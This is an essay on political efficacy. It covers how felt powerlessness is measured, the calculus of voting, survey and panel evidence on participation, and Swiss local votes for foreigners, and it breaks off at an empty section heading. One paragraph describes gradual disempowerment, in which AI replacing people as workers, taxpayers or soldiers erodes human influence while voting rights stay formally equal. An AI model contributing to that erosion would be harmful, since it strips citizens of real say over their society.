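# Political efficacy and how felt powerlessness affects the use, value and defence of an equal say

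## What political efficacy is and how it is measured

Political efficacy is a person's belief that they can understand and influence politics, and that government responds to people like them. Researchers at the University of Michigan first asked American voters about it in 1952, and surveys in many other countries now include translations of their questions. Political scientists use the answers mainly to explain who takes part in politics.

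The belief also matters for how secure democratic rights are. A democracy gives its citizens a formal equal say, meaning a legal right to the same vote or voice as everyone else, whatever its effect on the outcome. In a country of many millions, one person's effect is tiny, and many people think it is zero. Will people who think their influence is negligible still use, value and defend their equal say?

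Using a right means exercising it. Valuing it means caring about having it, which a person can do without ever exercising it. Defending it means giving up money or time, or facing danger, to keep it when somebody tries to take it away.

Even in ordinary settings, people who value an equal say don't always use or defend it, and people who use it don't always value it. For example, an owner in a cooperative apartment building of 300 households, with one vote each, might skip the annual meeting for six years but still be furious if the board struck her off the voting roll. If the board then proposed to restrict votes to the owners of larger flats, stopping it would take several evenings of knocking on doors and a share of a lawyer's bill, so she might complain but do nothing. She values her vote but neither uses nor defends it. Her neighbour might vote every year because his wife does, yet be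 willing to give up his vote for a better parking space. Turnout figures would make him look like the more committed member.

### The survey questions

The classic definition comes from *The Voter Decides* (1954), by Angus Campbell, Gerald Gurin and Warren Miller. Arzheimer (2008), in *Political Efficacy*, gives it as a sense that what one person does in politics "does have, or can have, an impact" on how politics goes, and hence that doing one's civic duties is worth while. That definition runs two claims together. A person can deny that their vote has any impact and still think it worth casting, and people of that sort matter a great deal to the question of an equal say. As Arzheimer notes, Campbell and his colleagues expected people who feel influential to participate more, and wrote the expectation into the concept itself. (It has held up as a correlation: Oser, Grinson and colleagues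 (2022), in *How Political Efficacy Relates to Online and Offline Political Participation*, pooled 48 studies and found a positive link.)

For the 1952 questions, the Michigan group picked statements that seemed interesting given the politics of the day, without drawing on any theory, and asked people whether they agreed. Two of the statements were "I don't think public officials care much what people like me think" and "People like me don't have any say about what the government does". Another was that politics is sometimes "so complicated that a person like me can't really understand what's going on", and the last was that voting is the only way for people like the respondent to have a say.

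In 1959 the political scientist Robert Lane pointed out that these statements concern two different beliefs. Someone who agrees that officials don't care, or that people like them have no say, is judging the political system. Political scientists call the opposite belief, that government and institutions respond to what citizens want, external efficacy. Someone who finds politics too complicated is judging their own ability, and the opposite of this is internal efficacy, the belief that one is competent to understand politics and take part in it. Lane also classed the statement that voting is the only way to have a say as internal. George Balch later used survey data to show that answers fall into these two groups, which are separate but closely related.

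A constitutional lawyer may understand every clause of a bill and be sure that parliament will ignore her, while her client may find politics baffling and yet assume that officials listen to people like him. Arzheimer reports that some theorists of democracy even thought the client's mix of confusion about politics and confidence that officials listen was the best one for stability, because too much participation could overload the system.

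Researchers agree less on which questions measure internal and external efficacy than on the distinction itself. Mierina, in *Political Alienation and Government-Society Relations in Post-Communist Countries*, uses the "no say" statement to measure internal efficacy, reasoning that it reflects confidence in one's own ability to influence decisions. Lane had classed it as external. Mierina's data, from an international survey of some thirty countries, support Lane's classification. Answers to "no say" correlate at 0.36 with answers on whether the average citizen has considerable influence on politics, but at only 0.2 with measures of political interest and understanding. None of these correlations is large. Comparing two studies of "internal efficacy" therefore requires checking which questions each one used.

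In 1988 the American National Election Study, which continued the Michigan surveys, added four new questions that measured internal efficacy better. *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study* (Niemi, Craig and Mattei, 1991) reports that answers to the four questions were correlated. Factor analysis, a method for finding which answers rise and fall together, showed that the questions measured a single thing, distinct from both external efficacy and trust. The way interviewers presented the questions made no difference to the answers. Respondents choose among five options from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and their four answers add up to a total between 0 and 16 (EMERGE, *Internal Political Efficacy Scale*).

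The measure of external efficacy has not been improved in this way, and its long time series needs some care. Agreement with the old statements always counts as low efficacy, so people who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out look more powerless than they feel. The wording and answer options have also changed. According to *Public Offices Don't Care*, a compilation of the American data, the statement about officials was asked without its opening "I don't think" in 1990, with it again in 1992, and permanently without it from 1994, while a neutral answer became available only in 1988. A modest rise or fall between two decades may partly reflect these changes to the questionnaire.

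Collective efficacy, which is distinct from both internal and external efficacy, is the belief that one's group can bring about change by acting together. A nurse may be certain that no minister will ever read her letter and equally certain that a strike by every nurse in the country would end in a pay rise. The 1952 statements are poor at detecting her confidence in the strike, partly because a respondent can take "people like me" to mean either "I, being an ordinary person" or "all of us together". A direct question would name both the group and the joint action, such as "If the nurses of this country acted together, could they change government policy on pay?"

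The difference may help to explain two seemingly inconsistent results from the 2025 trust survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. In the survey, 68% of respondents said that voting influences what government does, but only 31% thought it likely that the political system lets people like them have a say. The answers are consistent if respondents took the first question to be about the electorate as a whole and the second to be about people like themselves, though the survey can't confirm this.

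### Trust and interest

Researchers confuse external efficacy with trust in government more often than with any other concept. *Subjective Political Efficacy and Political Trust*, a report for the American National Election Studies, describes "considerable confusion" between the two from the start. Mierina separates them by the stage of politics they concern. Efficacy concerns inputs, or whether citizens can affect decisions, while trust concerns outputs, or whether the authorities act in people's interests regardless of public pressure.

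Combining political efficacy with trust in government gives four attitudes, which Mierina takes from the sociologist Jeffery Paige. People high in both actively support the existing structure, and people low in both are alienated. Dissidents feel effective but distrust the government, while subordinate people trust it but feel unable to affect it. The subordinate attitude is at least as worrying as the alienated one for the defence of an equal say, because people who feel powerless but well looked after may see little reason to object to losing the right to vote.

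In practice, political efficacy and trust tend to occur together. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports a 47-percentage-point gap in trust between people who feel the system gives them a say and people who don't. This could be because being heard increases trust, because trusting people assume somebody is listening, or because the survey questions overlap.

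A pilot survey in 1987 tried to measure internal efficacy, external efficacy and trust separately. Craig, Niemi and Shingles (1988), in *1987 Pilot Study*, a memo to the election study's overseers, listed five attitudes that the survey's questions were meant to capture. These were internal efficacy and two versions each of external efficacy and trust, one about the system of government and one about the people currently in office. Craig, Niemi and Silver (1990), in *Political efficacy and trust*, reported that four of the five emerged clearly from more than thirty-five questions, and that external efficacy could be distinguished from trust on at least one way of measuring it. The distinction between system and officeholders deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a citizen who thinks the present government won't listen to her has a good reason to hold on to her vote, but loses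 that reason if she thinks no government ever could.

Interest in politics is easier to separate from efficacy, at least in theory. Denters and Geurts (1993), in *Aspects of political alienation*, adopt a definition of interest as the degree to which politics makes a citizen curious. Many people follow elections with no thought of affecting the result. Some efficacy scales, including Mierina's, nevertheless include interest as a component, so a high score may partly reflect curiosity rather than a sense of influence.

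### Felt powerlessness as a kind of alienation

Felt powerlessness is the belief that one has little or no influence, whether or not the belief is accurate. Older sociological work treated it as a form of alienation. In *On The Meaning of Alienation* (1959), the sociologist Melvin Seeman found that writers had been using "alienation" in five senses: powerlessness, meaninglessness, normlessness, isolation and self-estrangement. He defined powerlessness as a person's expectation that their own behaviour cannot bring about the outcomes they seek. His definition concerns what a person expects, whereas Marx had meant an objective condition of workers who do not control what they make.

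Finifter (1970), in *Dimensions of Political Alienation*, carried four of the five over to politics. She left out self-estrangement, because she could not see what it would mean to be estranged from oneself with respect to a government. In the political versions:

- Powerlessness is the feeling that one cannot influence what government decides.
- Meaninglessness is the feeling that politics follows no intelligible pattern, so that one cannot tell what any choice would lead to.
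- Normlessness is the perception that officials break the rules that ought to bind them. (Seeman had used the word differently.)
- Isolation is a rejection of political goals and norms that most other people share.

Denters and Geurts, like most of the literature, treat low efficacy and political powerlessness as the same thing. Political alienation is a broader, lasting estrangement from politics, and felt powerlessness is one dimension of it. A person can therefore feel powerless without being alienated in the other senses. For example, they may understand the parties' programmes, think officials are honest and share the country's political ideals, but feel powerless because they are one voter among many. Finifter analysed survey answers from 970 Americans and obtained separate scales for powerlessness and normlessness, which is some evidence that people distinguish the two.

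Finifter's powerlessness scale also shows how easily a measure of people's beliefs about their influence can pick up whether they participate. Two of its questions asked how likely respondents were to do something about an unjust law or local regulation, which is closer to predicting their own behaviour than to estimating their influence. Finifter was more careful about this than most later users of such scales. She noticed the problem, rebuilt the scale without those questions and found that its correlation with participation barely changed.

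### The calculus of voting

How much influence does one voter have? The usual tool for thinking about this is the calculus of voting, which William Riker and Peter Ordeshook set out in 1968, building on earlier work by the economist Anthony Downs. On their account a person votes if

pB + D > C

Here p is the probability that the person's vote is decisive, meaning that it changes the outcome because the other votes are tied or one short of a tie. B is what the person would gain if their preferred side won. C is what the person gives up to vote, such as the time it takes to get to the polls and work out whom to support. D is any reward from voting itself, whoever wins. The main candidate is the satisfaction of meeting a duty to vote, which the person believes they have even if their vote changes nothing.

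Suppose that p is one in ten million and that B, the value to the voter of the right result, is $10,000, which is generous for most people. Then pB is a tenth of a cent. If an hour at the polling station costs the voter $10 worth of time, D has to make up almost all of the $10. Caring more about the result makes little difference, because B would have to exceed $100 million before pB alone covered the hour.

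*The Ethical Voter*, a 1975 article, concludes that "no rational egoist should bother voting", but observes that people vote in large numbers anyway. The standard explanation is that they usually do so out of civic duty. Other motives unrelated to changing the result would fit the formula equally well, such as party loyalty, the pleasure of voting against somebody, or the wish to avoid explaining to others why one didn't vote.

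Riker and Ordeshook's article drew an obvious objection to D, the duty term. If D can take whatever value makes voting worthwhile, then everyone who votes must have had enough of it, and the theory rules nothing out. A later retrospective, *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), acknowledges that adding D raised the question of whether rationality had become a tautology. It also recalls that the original point was that people respond logically to how close an election is, not that they vote out of duty. Measuring duty separately and checking whether it predicts who votes avoids the circularity. The Michigan surveys asked about citizen duty for a time but stopped in 1964, partly because the duty scale turned out to be very similar to the efficacy scale. This makes it harder to learn from old surveys whether people vote because they feel influential or because they feel obliged.

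The argument also depends on the voter being an egoist. Suppose that the better government would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people, and that the voter cares about each of them as much as about herself. B is now $10 billion, and pB is $1,000, easily worth an hour of her time. She can believe that her vote will almost certainly change nothing and still have a reason to cast it based entirely on its possible effect. The calculation assumes that she is right about which government is better, and few people are quite so impartial. So voters who count mainly their own gains need duty or some other non-instrumental motive to vote, but altruists may not.

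### When low efficacy is accurate

If the chance that one vote decides an election is anywhere near one in ten million, a citizen who says "my vote won't decide the election" is correct. On this point, people with low efficacy scores may be more accurate than people with high scores, although much commentary treats low efficacy as a problem for civics lessons to fix.

In *Political efficacy*, Daudt, van der Maesen and Mokken (1968) took from David Easton and Jack Dennis a distinction between efficacy as a norm (citizens in a democracy ought to feel able to act effectively), as a feeling, and as conduct that influences events. Schooling teaches the norm and tends to raise the feeling. It can do so even for people whose means of influence they called "infinitesimally small". But people may also judge their own situation by the norm and conclude that they fall short. In a 1966 survey of 1,513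 registered voters in Amsterdam, they found that people who experienced few opportunities to act on the norm had a lower sense of efficacy than their education would predict. They interpreted many of the low scores as awareness of a real lack of influence.

Whether a feeling of powerlessness is accurate depends on the belief behind it. "My vote will not decide the election" is nearly always true. "People like me have no say" is a claim about a whole group. It can be false even if no member ever casts a decisive vote, because a party that loses all the group's votes may lose office, but it can also be true if governments ignore the group however it votes. Answers to the standard survey statements do not show which of the two beliefs a respondent had in mind.

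The same Amsterdam survey offers an early sign that feeling powerless and not caring are different. Only 31% of respondents rejected the statement that people like them have no say in what the government does, but 80% rejected the statement that, with so many others voting, it didn't matter much to them whether they voted. So at least 49% of the sample cared whether they voted but did not reject the claim that they had no say. Dutch law at the time obliged voters to appear at the polling station, and 66% denied that they would stay away without that obligation. These survey answers required no action, so they are evidence of whether respondents valued their vote and intended to use it, but hardly of whether they would defend it. Daudt and colleagues added all of these statements together into a single efficacy score, which hides the contrast between feeling powerless and not caring.

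A person's actual influence can also change while their legal rights stay the same. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people in the roles that gave them influence, such as worker, taxpayer or soldier. It can happen without a coup or the repeal of anyone's right to vote, so people could keep a formally equal say after losing most of the influence that once came with it.

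## Survey evidence on felt powerlessness and participation

People who feel politically powerless participate less than people who feel influential. This difference appears in most surveys designed to detect it, but it is smaller than the attention given to political efficacy would suggest, and much of it disappears once researchers control for other differences between people. Nearly all of this evidence is about whether people use their say. Researchers ask respondents whether they voted or went to a meeting, but hardly ever what they would give up to keep the right to do so.

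### How strong the link is

The most thorough estimate of the link between efficacy and participation comes from Oser and colleagues, who tested whether efficacy matters less for online participation, such as signing an electronic petition, than for offline participation, such as attending a meeting. Critics call online activism "slacktivism". If the people who do it privately agreed, they should be no more confident of their influence than people who do nothing. Oser and colleagues included only studies that had measured efficacy and both kinds of participation in the same sample, which left 48 of 1,356 candidates. These studies contained 184 estimates of the link, from 51,860 respondents surveyed in 28 countries between 2000 and 2016.

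Some of the studies reported the correlation between efficacy and participation without adjusting for other factors. For offline participation, it averaged 0.38. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so efficacy accounts for about 14% of the differences in how much people participate. If we split a population into halves by efficacy and again by participation, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.38 means that about 62% of the more confident half are also in the more active half, compared with 38% of the less confident half. That is a real difference, but many active people still feel powerless.

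Most of the estimates came instead from statistical models with controls, which compare people who are alike in other respects, typically age and education. In these models, the average for offline participation was 0.154, or about 2% of the variation. The split would now be 55% to 45%. Figures for online participation were slightly lower than for offline on both methods, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't support the suspicion about slacktivism.

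Controls shrink the link so much because people who feel politically effective often have other advantages that make them participate more. A retired headteacher, for example, is likely to feel that she understands politics and that officials will answer her letters. She also has free afternoons, knows several councillors and has spent her life speaking in public, so she would probably go to more meetings than a young warehouse worker even if both felt equally influential. In the raw correlation, all of her extra activity counts towards the link with efficacy, and controls remove the part that goes with her age and education.

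Controls can also hide part of efficacy's effect. If feeling influential makes people follow the news, and following the news leads them to participate, a model that holds political knowledge constant misses that indirect effect. This seems to have mattered little, because the estimates for offline participation were not significantly different in models that controlled for political knowledge or interest. The two averages also come from different sets of studies. The raw figure rests on 45 estimates from 14 datasets and the controlled one on 183 estimates from 41, so the controls may not explain the whole gap between them.

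The controlled figure may even be too high. To put their estimates on a common scale, Oser and colleagues used a standard formula that converts regression coefficients into approximate correlations and adds 0.05 to every coefficient that isn't negative. Their list of results therefore jumps from just below zero to 0.053, with nothing in between. Without the added 0.05, the offline average would be roughly 0.11, or about 1% of the variation.

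Results also vary between studies. Of the 183 estimates, 33 are negative, meaning that people who felt more powerless participated more. Oser and colleagues calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from −0.11 to 0.38. They also found signs of modest publication bias for offline participation, which would mean that studies with weak or negative results were less likely to be published.

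A bigger limitation for the question of an equal say is that these figures do not measure turnout. Most of the studies measured participation with an index that adds up several activities, such as contacting an official, volunteering for a campaign or joining a protest. Someone who votes at every election but does nothing else scores low on such an index. Yet voting is the activity that the law makes equal, since each citizen has one vote but can write any number of letters to a minister. Voting also takes less time and effort than the other activities, and one would expect a belief in one's influence to matter most for activities that take an evening or a weekend.

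The link with offline participation also seemed to depend on the country. In the larger dataset, it was weaker where elections were cleaner, speech was freer and civil society was stronger. Oser and colleagues suggest that individual confidence may matter less as a motive where democratic institutions work well. I would not put much weight on this idea, though it is attractive because it would mean that people who doubt themselves still participate where institutions are good.

 

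Oser and colleagues ran 32 tests, covering eight features of countries, two kinds of participation and two datasets. Three results were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two, and none of the three held in the smaller dataset of raw correlations.

### Feeling competent and feeling heard

Felt powerlessness can come from doubting oneself (low internal efficacy) or from doubting the government (low external efficacy). According to Oser and colleagues, decades of research have linked offline participation more strongly to internal efficacy than to external efficacy. *Powerless in the digital age* (2023), a review of 193 studies, found that digital media use also correlates positively with both kinds of efficacy, and more strongly with internal efficacy. Digital media use includes reading the news as well as taking part, so the review is only indirect evidence about participation.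 Its proposed explanation is that getting information online makes people feel informed, which leads them to participate online.

The weaker link with external efficacy makes sense, because doubting that the government will respond can either discourage or encourage participation. A man who thinks officials ignore people like him has less reason to write to them but may have more reason to vote them out. Doubting one's own competence only discourages participation, because someone who can't tell the parties apart will find it hard to choose between them, whether or not the winners would listen.

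The link between felt powerlessness and participation is less clear in studies of turnout alone. In *The Rise and Fall of Political Alienation in Predicting Trump Support*, Barber and Davies used the American National Election Studies survey of the 2024 presidential election. They separated felt powerlessness, which they call inefficacy, from cynicism, by which they mean distrust of officials and institutions. More cynical people were more likely to abstain than to vote for either major candidate. The form of alienation that went with abstaining was therefore distrust, which a person can feel while believing that their vote matters a great deal.

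Non-voters also give powerlessness as a reason for not voting. In Pew Research Center's *Voters’ and nonvoters’ experiences with the 2024 election*, many non-voters said that they disliked politics or didn't think their vote would make a difference. These answers are hard to interpret without asking voters the same thing, because the calculus of voting implies that nearly everyone who voted could also have truthfully said that their vote would make no difference.

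### Turnout and external efficacy since 1952

If alienation lowers turnout, turnout should fall in a country whose citizens feel less and less heard. The United States is the best place to check, because surveys there have asked the Michigan group's questions for more than seventy years. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, combined the statements about having no say and about officials not caring into a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more external efficacy. The average fell from 68 in 1952 to 47 in 2000 and 22 in 2024.

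Falling external efficacy has not always been accompanied by falling turnout in presidential elections. By 2000, external efficacy had fallen by 21 points, and turnout had fallen from a little over 60% of eligible citizens in 1952 to about 54%. An observer at the time could reasonably have concluded that one decline was causing the other. Over the next 24 years, external efficacy fell by another 25 points, but turnout rose to roughly two-thirds in 2020 and was about 64% in 2024.

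The changes to the wording and answer options are too small to explain the 46-point drop in efficacy. A change in who answers is a more serious concern, because the response rate for the face-to-face survey fell from 70% in 1976 to 33% in 2024, and the survey added an online version in 2012. However, Druckman and colleagues found the same general trend in the face-to-face interviews alone. If people who feel powerless are especially likely to refuse interviews, the true average is now even lower than 22.

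The fall was spread across social groups. The blog post *I don't make the rules, part 2* (Just the Social Facts, 2021) tracks responses to the statement about having no say from 1952 onwards and shows a decline in efficacy among both college graduates and non-graduates. In the early years, over 90% of graduates rejected the statement. The share of Americans with a degree has grown greatly since then, which should have raised average efficacy nationally. Druckman and colleagues report that Democrats and Black Americans used to have lower external efficacy than Republicans and white Americans, but that these gaps have closed.

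Pew Research Center's *More than 80% of Americans believe elected officials don’t care what people like them think* gives its main finding in its title. If 80% of eligible voters believed this in 2024, when 64% voted, then at least 44% of eligible voters must have voted while believing it, even if everyone who disagreed also voted. That is more than two-thirds of those who voted. The calculation is rough because Pew's figure covers all adults rather than eligible citizens, but only a large error would overturn the conclusion that most American voters feel unheard.

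The OECD's trust survey showed that feeling unheard is common in other rich democracies as well. In Latin America and the Caribbean, Cassell (2021) found in *Representation in the Americas* that wealthier and better-educated people were less likely than others to believe that politicians care about the public's concerns. Educated people vote more than others in many countries, so the citizens who feel least heard aren't necessarily the ones who stay at home.

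### How both findings can be true

Turnout can rise as more people feel powerless, even if those people participate less than others in every survey. In a made-up country, 60% of citizens feel heard and 65% of them vote, while the other 40% feel unheard and 45% of them vote. Overall turnout is 57%. A generation later, only 20% feel heard and 72% of them vote, while 80% feel unheard and 62% of them vote. Turnout is now 64%. People who feel unheard vote less in both generations, so a survey in either would show the correlation. Overall turnout still rose because something else raised voting in both groups by more than the spread of powerlessness lowered it.

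In the United States, dislike of the other party is a strong candidate for explaining why people who feel unheard still vote. Druckman and colleagues report that supporters of each party rated the rival party at 41 out of 100 on average in 2000, and at 19 in 2024. A voter who detests the other party can vote just to make it lose, even if she doesn't believe her own party listens to her. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that over the past decade more Americans have thought their side was losing than winning on the issues they care about, which might make them feel both powerless and alarmed.

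Campaigns have also worked harder to get people to the polls. The Democratic Strategist (2025), a commentary site, cites a long period of political instability and figures from the campaign-finance tracker OpenSecrets showing that total election spending nearly tripled between 2000 and 2024, after inflation. The timing matches the rise in turnout, though many other things also rose in those years. Hatred of the other party and canvassing don't make a single vote more likely to decide an election, so if they do raise turnout, it is probably through the satisfaction of voting against somebody, social pressure, or concern for others affected by the result.

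A different explanation is that people distinguish between whether they are heard and whether elections have consequences. Someone can think that neither party cares about her and still be sure that one of them would close the local hospital. The Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, an international project that surveys people after national elections, asks whether it makes a difference who people vote for. In twenty countries between 1996 and 2016, the average answer stayed between 3.8 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

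### What can stand in for efficacy

A sense of duty is the most obvious substitute for efficacy, because it doesn't depend on having influence. Since 2012, the American National Election Studies (ANES) has asked whether people see voting as a duty or a choice. If duty takes the place of efficacy, then among people who report having no say, those who call voting a duty should turn out at nearly the same rate as people who feel heard, and those who call it a choice should turn out at a much lower rate. Even that result would need some caution, since people who have just voted may like to describe voting as a duty.

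Attachment to a party gives people another reason to vote, but it only partly substitutes for efficacy because the two go together. In the same twenty countries, about 47% of people felt close to a party, and they were more likely than others to think that it matters who people vote for. This gap widened over the two decades. People without a party therefore tend to lack both motives. If party loyalty faded in a country, its low-efficacy citizens might have less reason to keep voting than the American figures suggest.

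People who feel the political system ignores them can also vote for someone who promises to upset it. Druckman and colleagues connect low efficacy and low trust with the rise of the Tea Party and Donald Trump, though they acknowledge that this is speculation. The evidence on Trump's voters is mixed. An earlier analysis by Allamong, which Barber and Davies extended, found that cynicism predicted both turnout and support for Trump in 2016, but not in 2020, when he was president. The pattern did not return in 2024, when he was again challenging the party in power, as it should have if alienated people were drawn to him as an outsider. An outsider may bring alienated people to the polls once, but this case gives little reason to expect the effect to last. Turnout figures also don't distinguish voters who want to tear the system down from those who trust it.

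### What a single survey cannot show

These surveys cannot establish that feeling powerless keeps people from taking part, because taking part may itself make people feel more influential. Cassell found higher external efficacy in countries that had recently held elections, which suggests that the feeling can follow political events as well as precede them. Surveys also rely on people's own accounts of what they did, and some who say they voted did not.

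A woman who tells an interviewer that she didn't vote, and agrees that people like her have no say, may have stayed at home because she felt powerless. Or she may have worked a double shift on election day, and agreed with the statement because it seemed to fit someone who hadn't voted. Interviewing her before and after the election would help to distinguish these explanations, but only eight of the 48 studies that Oser and colleagues pooled had interviewed the same people more than once.

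## Panel studies and reforms that test cause and effect

In a panel study, researchers interview the same people at least twice to see whether feeling influential comes before participation or after it. Suppose 200 people go to no political meetings in 2020, and half of them feel they can influence politics while the other half feel powerless. By 2022, 20 of those who felt influential and 10 of those who felt powerless have started going to meetings. Nobody went in 2020, so attendance that year can't explain the difference. To test whether participation makes people feel more influential, researchers take people who felt equally powerless in 2020 and see whether those who went to meetings felt more influential by 2022 than those who didn't.

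Most panel studies make both comparisons with a pair of equations. If E is efficacy, P is participation, and 1 and 2 stand for the first and second interviews, then, leaving out control variables,

P2 = a·P1 + b·E1

E2 = c·E1 + d·P1

Here a and c measure how much people stay the same over time. If b is positive and d is zero, efficacy predicts later participation but not the reverse. The opposite holds if d is positive and b is zero. If both are positive, efficacy and participation reinforce each other.

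Showing that one change came before another does not prove that the first caused the second. A woman who joins a trade union in 2019 might feel more influential straight away but not go to her first meeting until 2021, when the union invites her. The union would have caused both changes, even though her confidence rose first. Panels also lose members between interviews, and those who stop answering questions about politics are often the least interested in it.

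### Whether confidence comes first

Alscher and Costa (2025), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Non-institutionalized Political Participation and Political Efficacy*, followed 444 German pupils, aged about 13 at the start, from seventh to eighth grade. They measured participation by asking how often the pupils signed petitions, joined demonstrations or refused to buy certain products. Pupils with higher internal efficacy in seventh grade participated more in eighth grade than pupils who had participated equally often in seventh. The coefficient (b in the first equation) was 0.29, so a pupil one standard deviation above average in internal efficacy would be about 0.29 standard deviations above average in participation a year later, other things being equal. Participation in seventh grade did not predict either kind of efficacy in eighth.

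This result is fragile. Without controls for gender, immigration background and type of school, the coefficient fell to 0.17, which could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on how the model handles external efficacy. The two kinds of efficacy had a correlation of 0.68, and when two predictors overlap that much, a model can give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one on weak evidence. This may explain why external efficacy had a coefficient of −0.26, just short of statistical significance, which would mean that among equally self-confident pupils, those who thought politicians were listening participated less. The simple correlation between external efficacy in seventh grade and participation in eighth was only 0.04. More than a third of the pupils gave no usable answers about external efficacy the second time. The measure of participation was also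 broad, and could count pupils as politically active for giving up meat.

Two panel studies of adults, both cited by Alscher and Costa, give the finding some support. In a German election panel, internal efficacy predicted participation three and seven years later. In an American panel, it predicted participation a few months later, but external efficacy did not.

Voting is harder to study in this way because most adults already have a habit of voting or abstaining. Garritzmann, Roßteutscher and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Turnout Among the Newly Enfranchised*, therefore studied young Germans facing their first elections. They surveyed more than 10,000 people after state elections in Schleswig-Holstein in 2017 and in Brandenburg and Saxony in 2019. They went back to the same people after the next national election, which came four months later in Schleswig-Holstein and two years later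 in the other two states. Fewer than one in five of the young people they first contacted took part in the study.

Respondents who placed their parents in the lower, working or lower middle class were less likely than others to say they had voted in the state election. In Schleswig-Holstein, 73% of them reported voting, compared with 86% of the rest, a gap of 13 percentage points. The gap was 12 points in the other two states. Respondents one step above the middle of a five-point scale of internal efficacy were about 5 points more likely to have voted than those in the middle.

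The link between efficacy and turnout was almost twice as strong for lower-class respondents, at roughly 8 percentage points of turnout per step in efficacy, compared with 4 for everyone else. Garritzmann and colleagues put the turnout gap between lower-class respondents with low and high efficacy at over 30 points, which fits a comparison between the two ends of the scale. Their explanation is that young people from better-off homes have other reasons to vote. For example, a lawyer's daughter who finds politics baffling may still vote because her parents take her along, while a cleaner's son whose parents never vote has little besides his own confidence to motivate him.

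Low efficacy nevertheless explains little of the gap between the classes, which barely narrowed when Garritzmann and colleagues compared respondents with the same level of efficacy. Whether the respondents' parents had voted explained more of it.

Garritzmann and colleagues first asked about efficacy after the state election, so the large differences in first-time turnout can't show that confidence came before voting. They argue that this timing makes their estimates conservative, because voting may have raised the confidence of disadvantaged young people the most and so narrowed the class gap in efficacy before the survey. That is a fair point about the class gap, but it undermines their other finding, that confidence and voting are more closely linked among lower-class young people. Voting could produce that stronger link by raising this group's confidence the most, even if confidence had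 no effect on who voted.

For the national election, the interviews were in the right order, with efficacy measured before the vote. In both classes, voting in the first election strongly predicted voting in the national one, and efficacy after the first election added little to the prediction. Garritzmann and colleagues conclude that efficacy helps people vote for the first time and matters much less after that. However, between 93% and 97% of each group reported voting in the national election, partly because the least political respondents had dropped out of the study. That leaves only about 60 non-voters across all three states, too few to rule out a moderate effect of efficacy.

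### What participation does to confidence

Participation can also change how people see the political system. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed the same Americans in 1972, 1974 and 1976, and a 1985 analysis in the *American Journal of Political Science* used their answers to estimate both how efficacy affects participation and how participation affects efficacy. Voting and campaigning raised efficacy, mainly external efficacy, even after controlling for education.

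If voting makes people feel heard whether or not officials listen, then voters' belief that officials listen is weak evidence that they do. Governments would also have a reason to hold elections that change very little, because voting itself would win them some support.

Campaign contact, like education, might produce this pattern. A party worker who knocks on a man's door in October may persuade him to vote and convince him that politicians care what he thinks. He would then feel more influential after the election because of the visit, not his vote. A model that uses the same interviews to estimate how voting and feeling influential affect each other also has to assume that some factors directly affect only one of them, and its results are only as good as those assumptions.

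Protest may affect people differently from voting. Alscher and Costa describe a Czech panel in which adolescents who had protested had higher internal efficacy a year and a half later but lower external efficacy. This makes sense if people learn by organising a march that they are capable of political action, but learn from the response that officials can ignore them. Many protests get no response, whereas every election puts somebody in office.

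Election results may also matter more to people who have worked to influence them. Marinthe, Lalot and colleagues (2026), in *Collective action hinders the increase in post-election trust among election losers*, surveyed 543 people before and after the British general election of 2024. Political trust rose on average, even among supporters of the losing parties, though theirs rose less. It didn't rise among people who had put a lot of effort into collective action, such as protest, and whose preferred local candidate lost. Marinthe and colleagues had expected defeat to make these activists less trusting, but their trust didn't fall.

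The survey measured trust, not efficacy, so it doesn't directly show that losing after a great effort makes people feel powerless. Committed activists may also have had objections to the whole political system before they began protesting, which no election would settle. In that case, the protests themselves did not affect their trust.

Britain also gives a direct reason to doubt that defeat makes people feel powerless. Using the Audit of Political Engagement, a survey series, Mckay (2018) reports in *Losers don't lose hope* that supporters of the winning party used to be more likely than others to believe they could change the country. By 2018, opposition supporters were more hopeful. This reversal could have happened without anyone changing their mind about their influence, if different people had come to support the government.

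### Giving foreigners a local vote

Reforms test cause and effect better than panels alone because they change people's actual say regardless of how influential they feel. In Switzerland, cantons decide whether foreign residents may vote locally, and a few leave the decision to their municipalities. Kayran and Nadler (2024), in *Local Alien Enfranchisement and External Efficacy Perceptions*, used the Swiss Household Panel. In most years from 1999 to 2014, the same people rated from 0 to 10 how much influence someone like them could have on government policy.

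Non-citizens rated their influence about 1.5 points lower than people who had been Swiss from birth. Their ratings were about 0.3 points higher with a local vote than without one, a fifth of that gap. Moving house does not explain the difference, since moves accounted for less than 1% of the changes in whether respondents lived somewhere with foreign voters. The reforms also reached places that were not unusually friendly to foreigners. The cantonal referendums passed with 52% in Geneva, 56% in Vaud and 58% in Fribourg, and in most cantons the result applied to every municipality, regardless of how its own residents had voted.

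The effect looks much smaller in a second analysis, in which Kayran and Nadler compared the same individuals before and after the reform. Non-citizens' average rating rose by 0.24, from 2.31 to 2.55, while that of Swiss citizens, who could already vote, rose by 0.19, from 3.83 to 4.02. Non-citizens therefore gained only 0.05 more than citizens. Kayran and Nadler report that this difference is statistically significant, but it is tiny on a scale from 0 to 10.

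How much the right to vote achieved depends on why the citizens' ratings rose. Many of the reforms were part of wider changes to cantonal constitutions. If those changes made everybody feel better heard, they probably raised the non-citizens' ratings too, in which case the vote itself added almost nothing. Kayran and Nadler think the other changes are unlikely to have had this effect. Citizens may instead have gained from the reform as well, perhaps because most of those who voted in the referendum had just got what they wanted. The full 0.24 could then be an effect of the new right.

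A big effect would have been surprising on either account, because the new right covered only local elections, while the survey question was about government policy in general. Kayran and Nadler also point out that non-citizens often don't vote in local elections even when they can, so any gain in felt influence must have gone partly to people who never voted. Having a right can apparently matter to people who don't use it, though a 0.24-point rise in felt influence is slight evidence of how much.

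Kayran and Nadler also considered whether citizens might feel less influential once they had to share elections with newcomers. They found no sign of this, and citizens' average sense of influence rose. It could still have fallen among those who voted against the reform, but the result shows that a larger electorate need not make existing voters feel less influential overall.

### Merging municipalities

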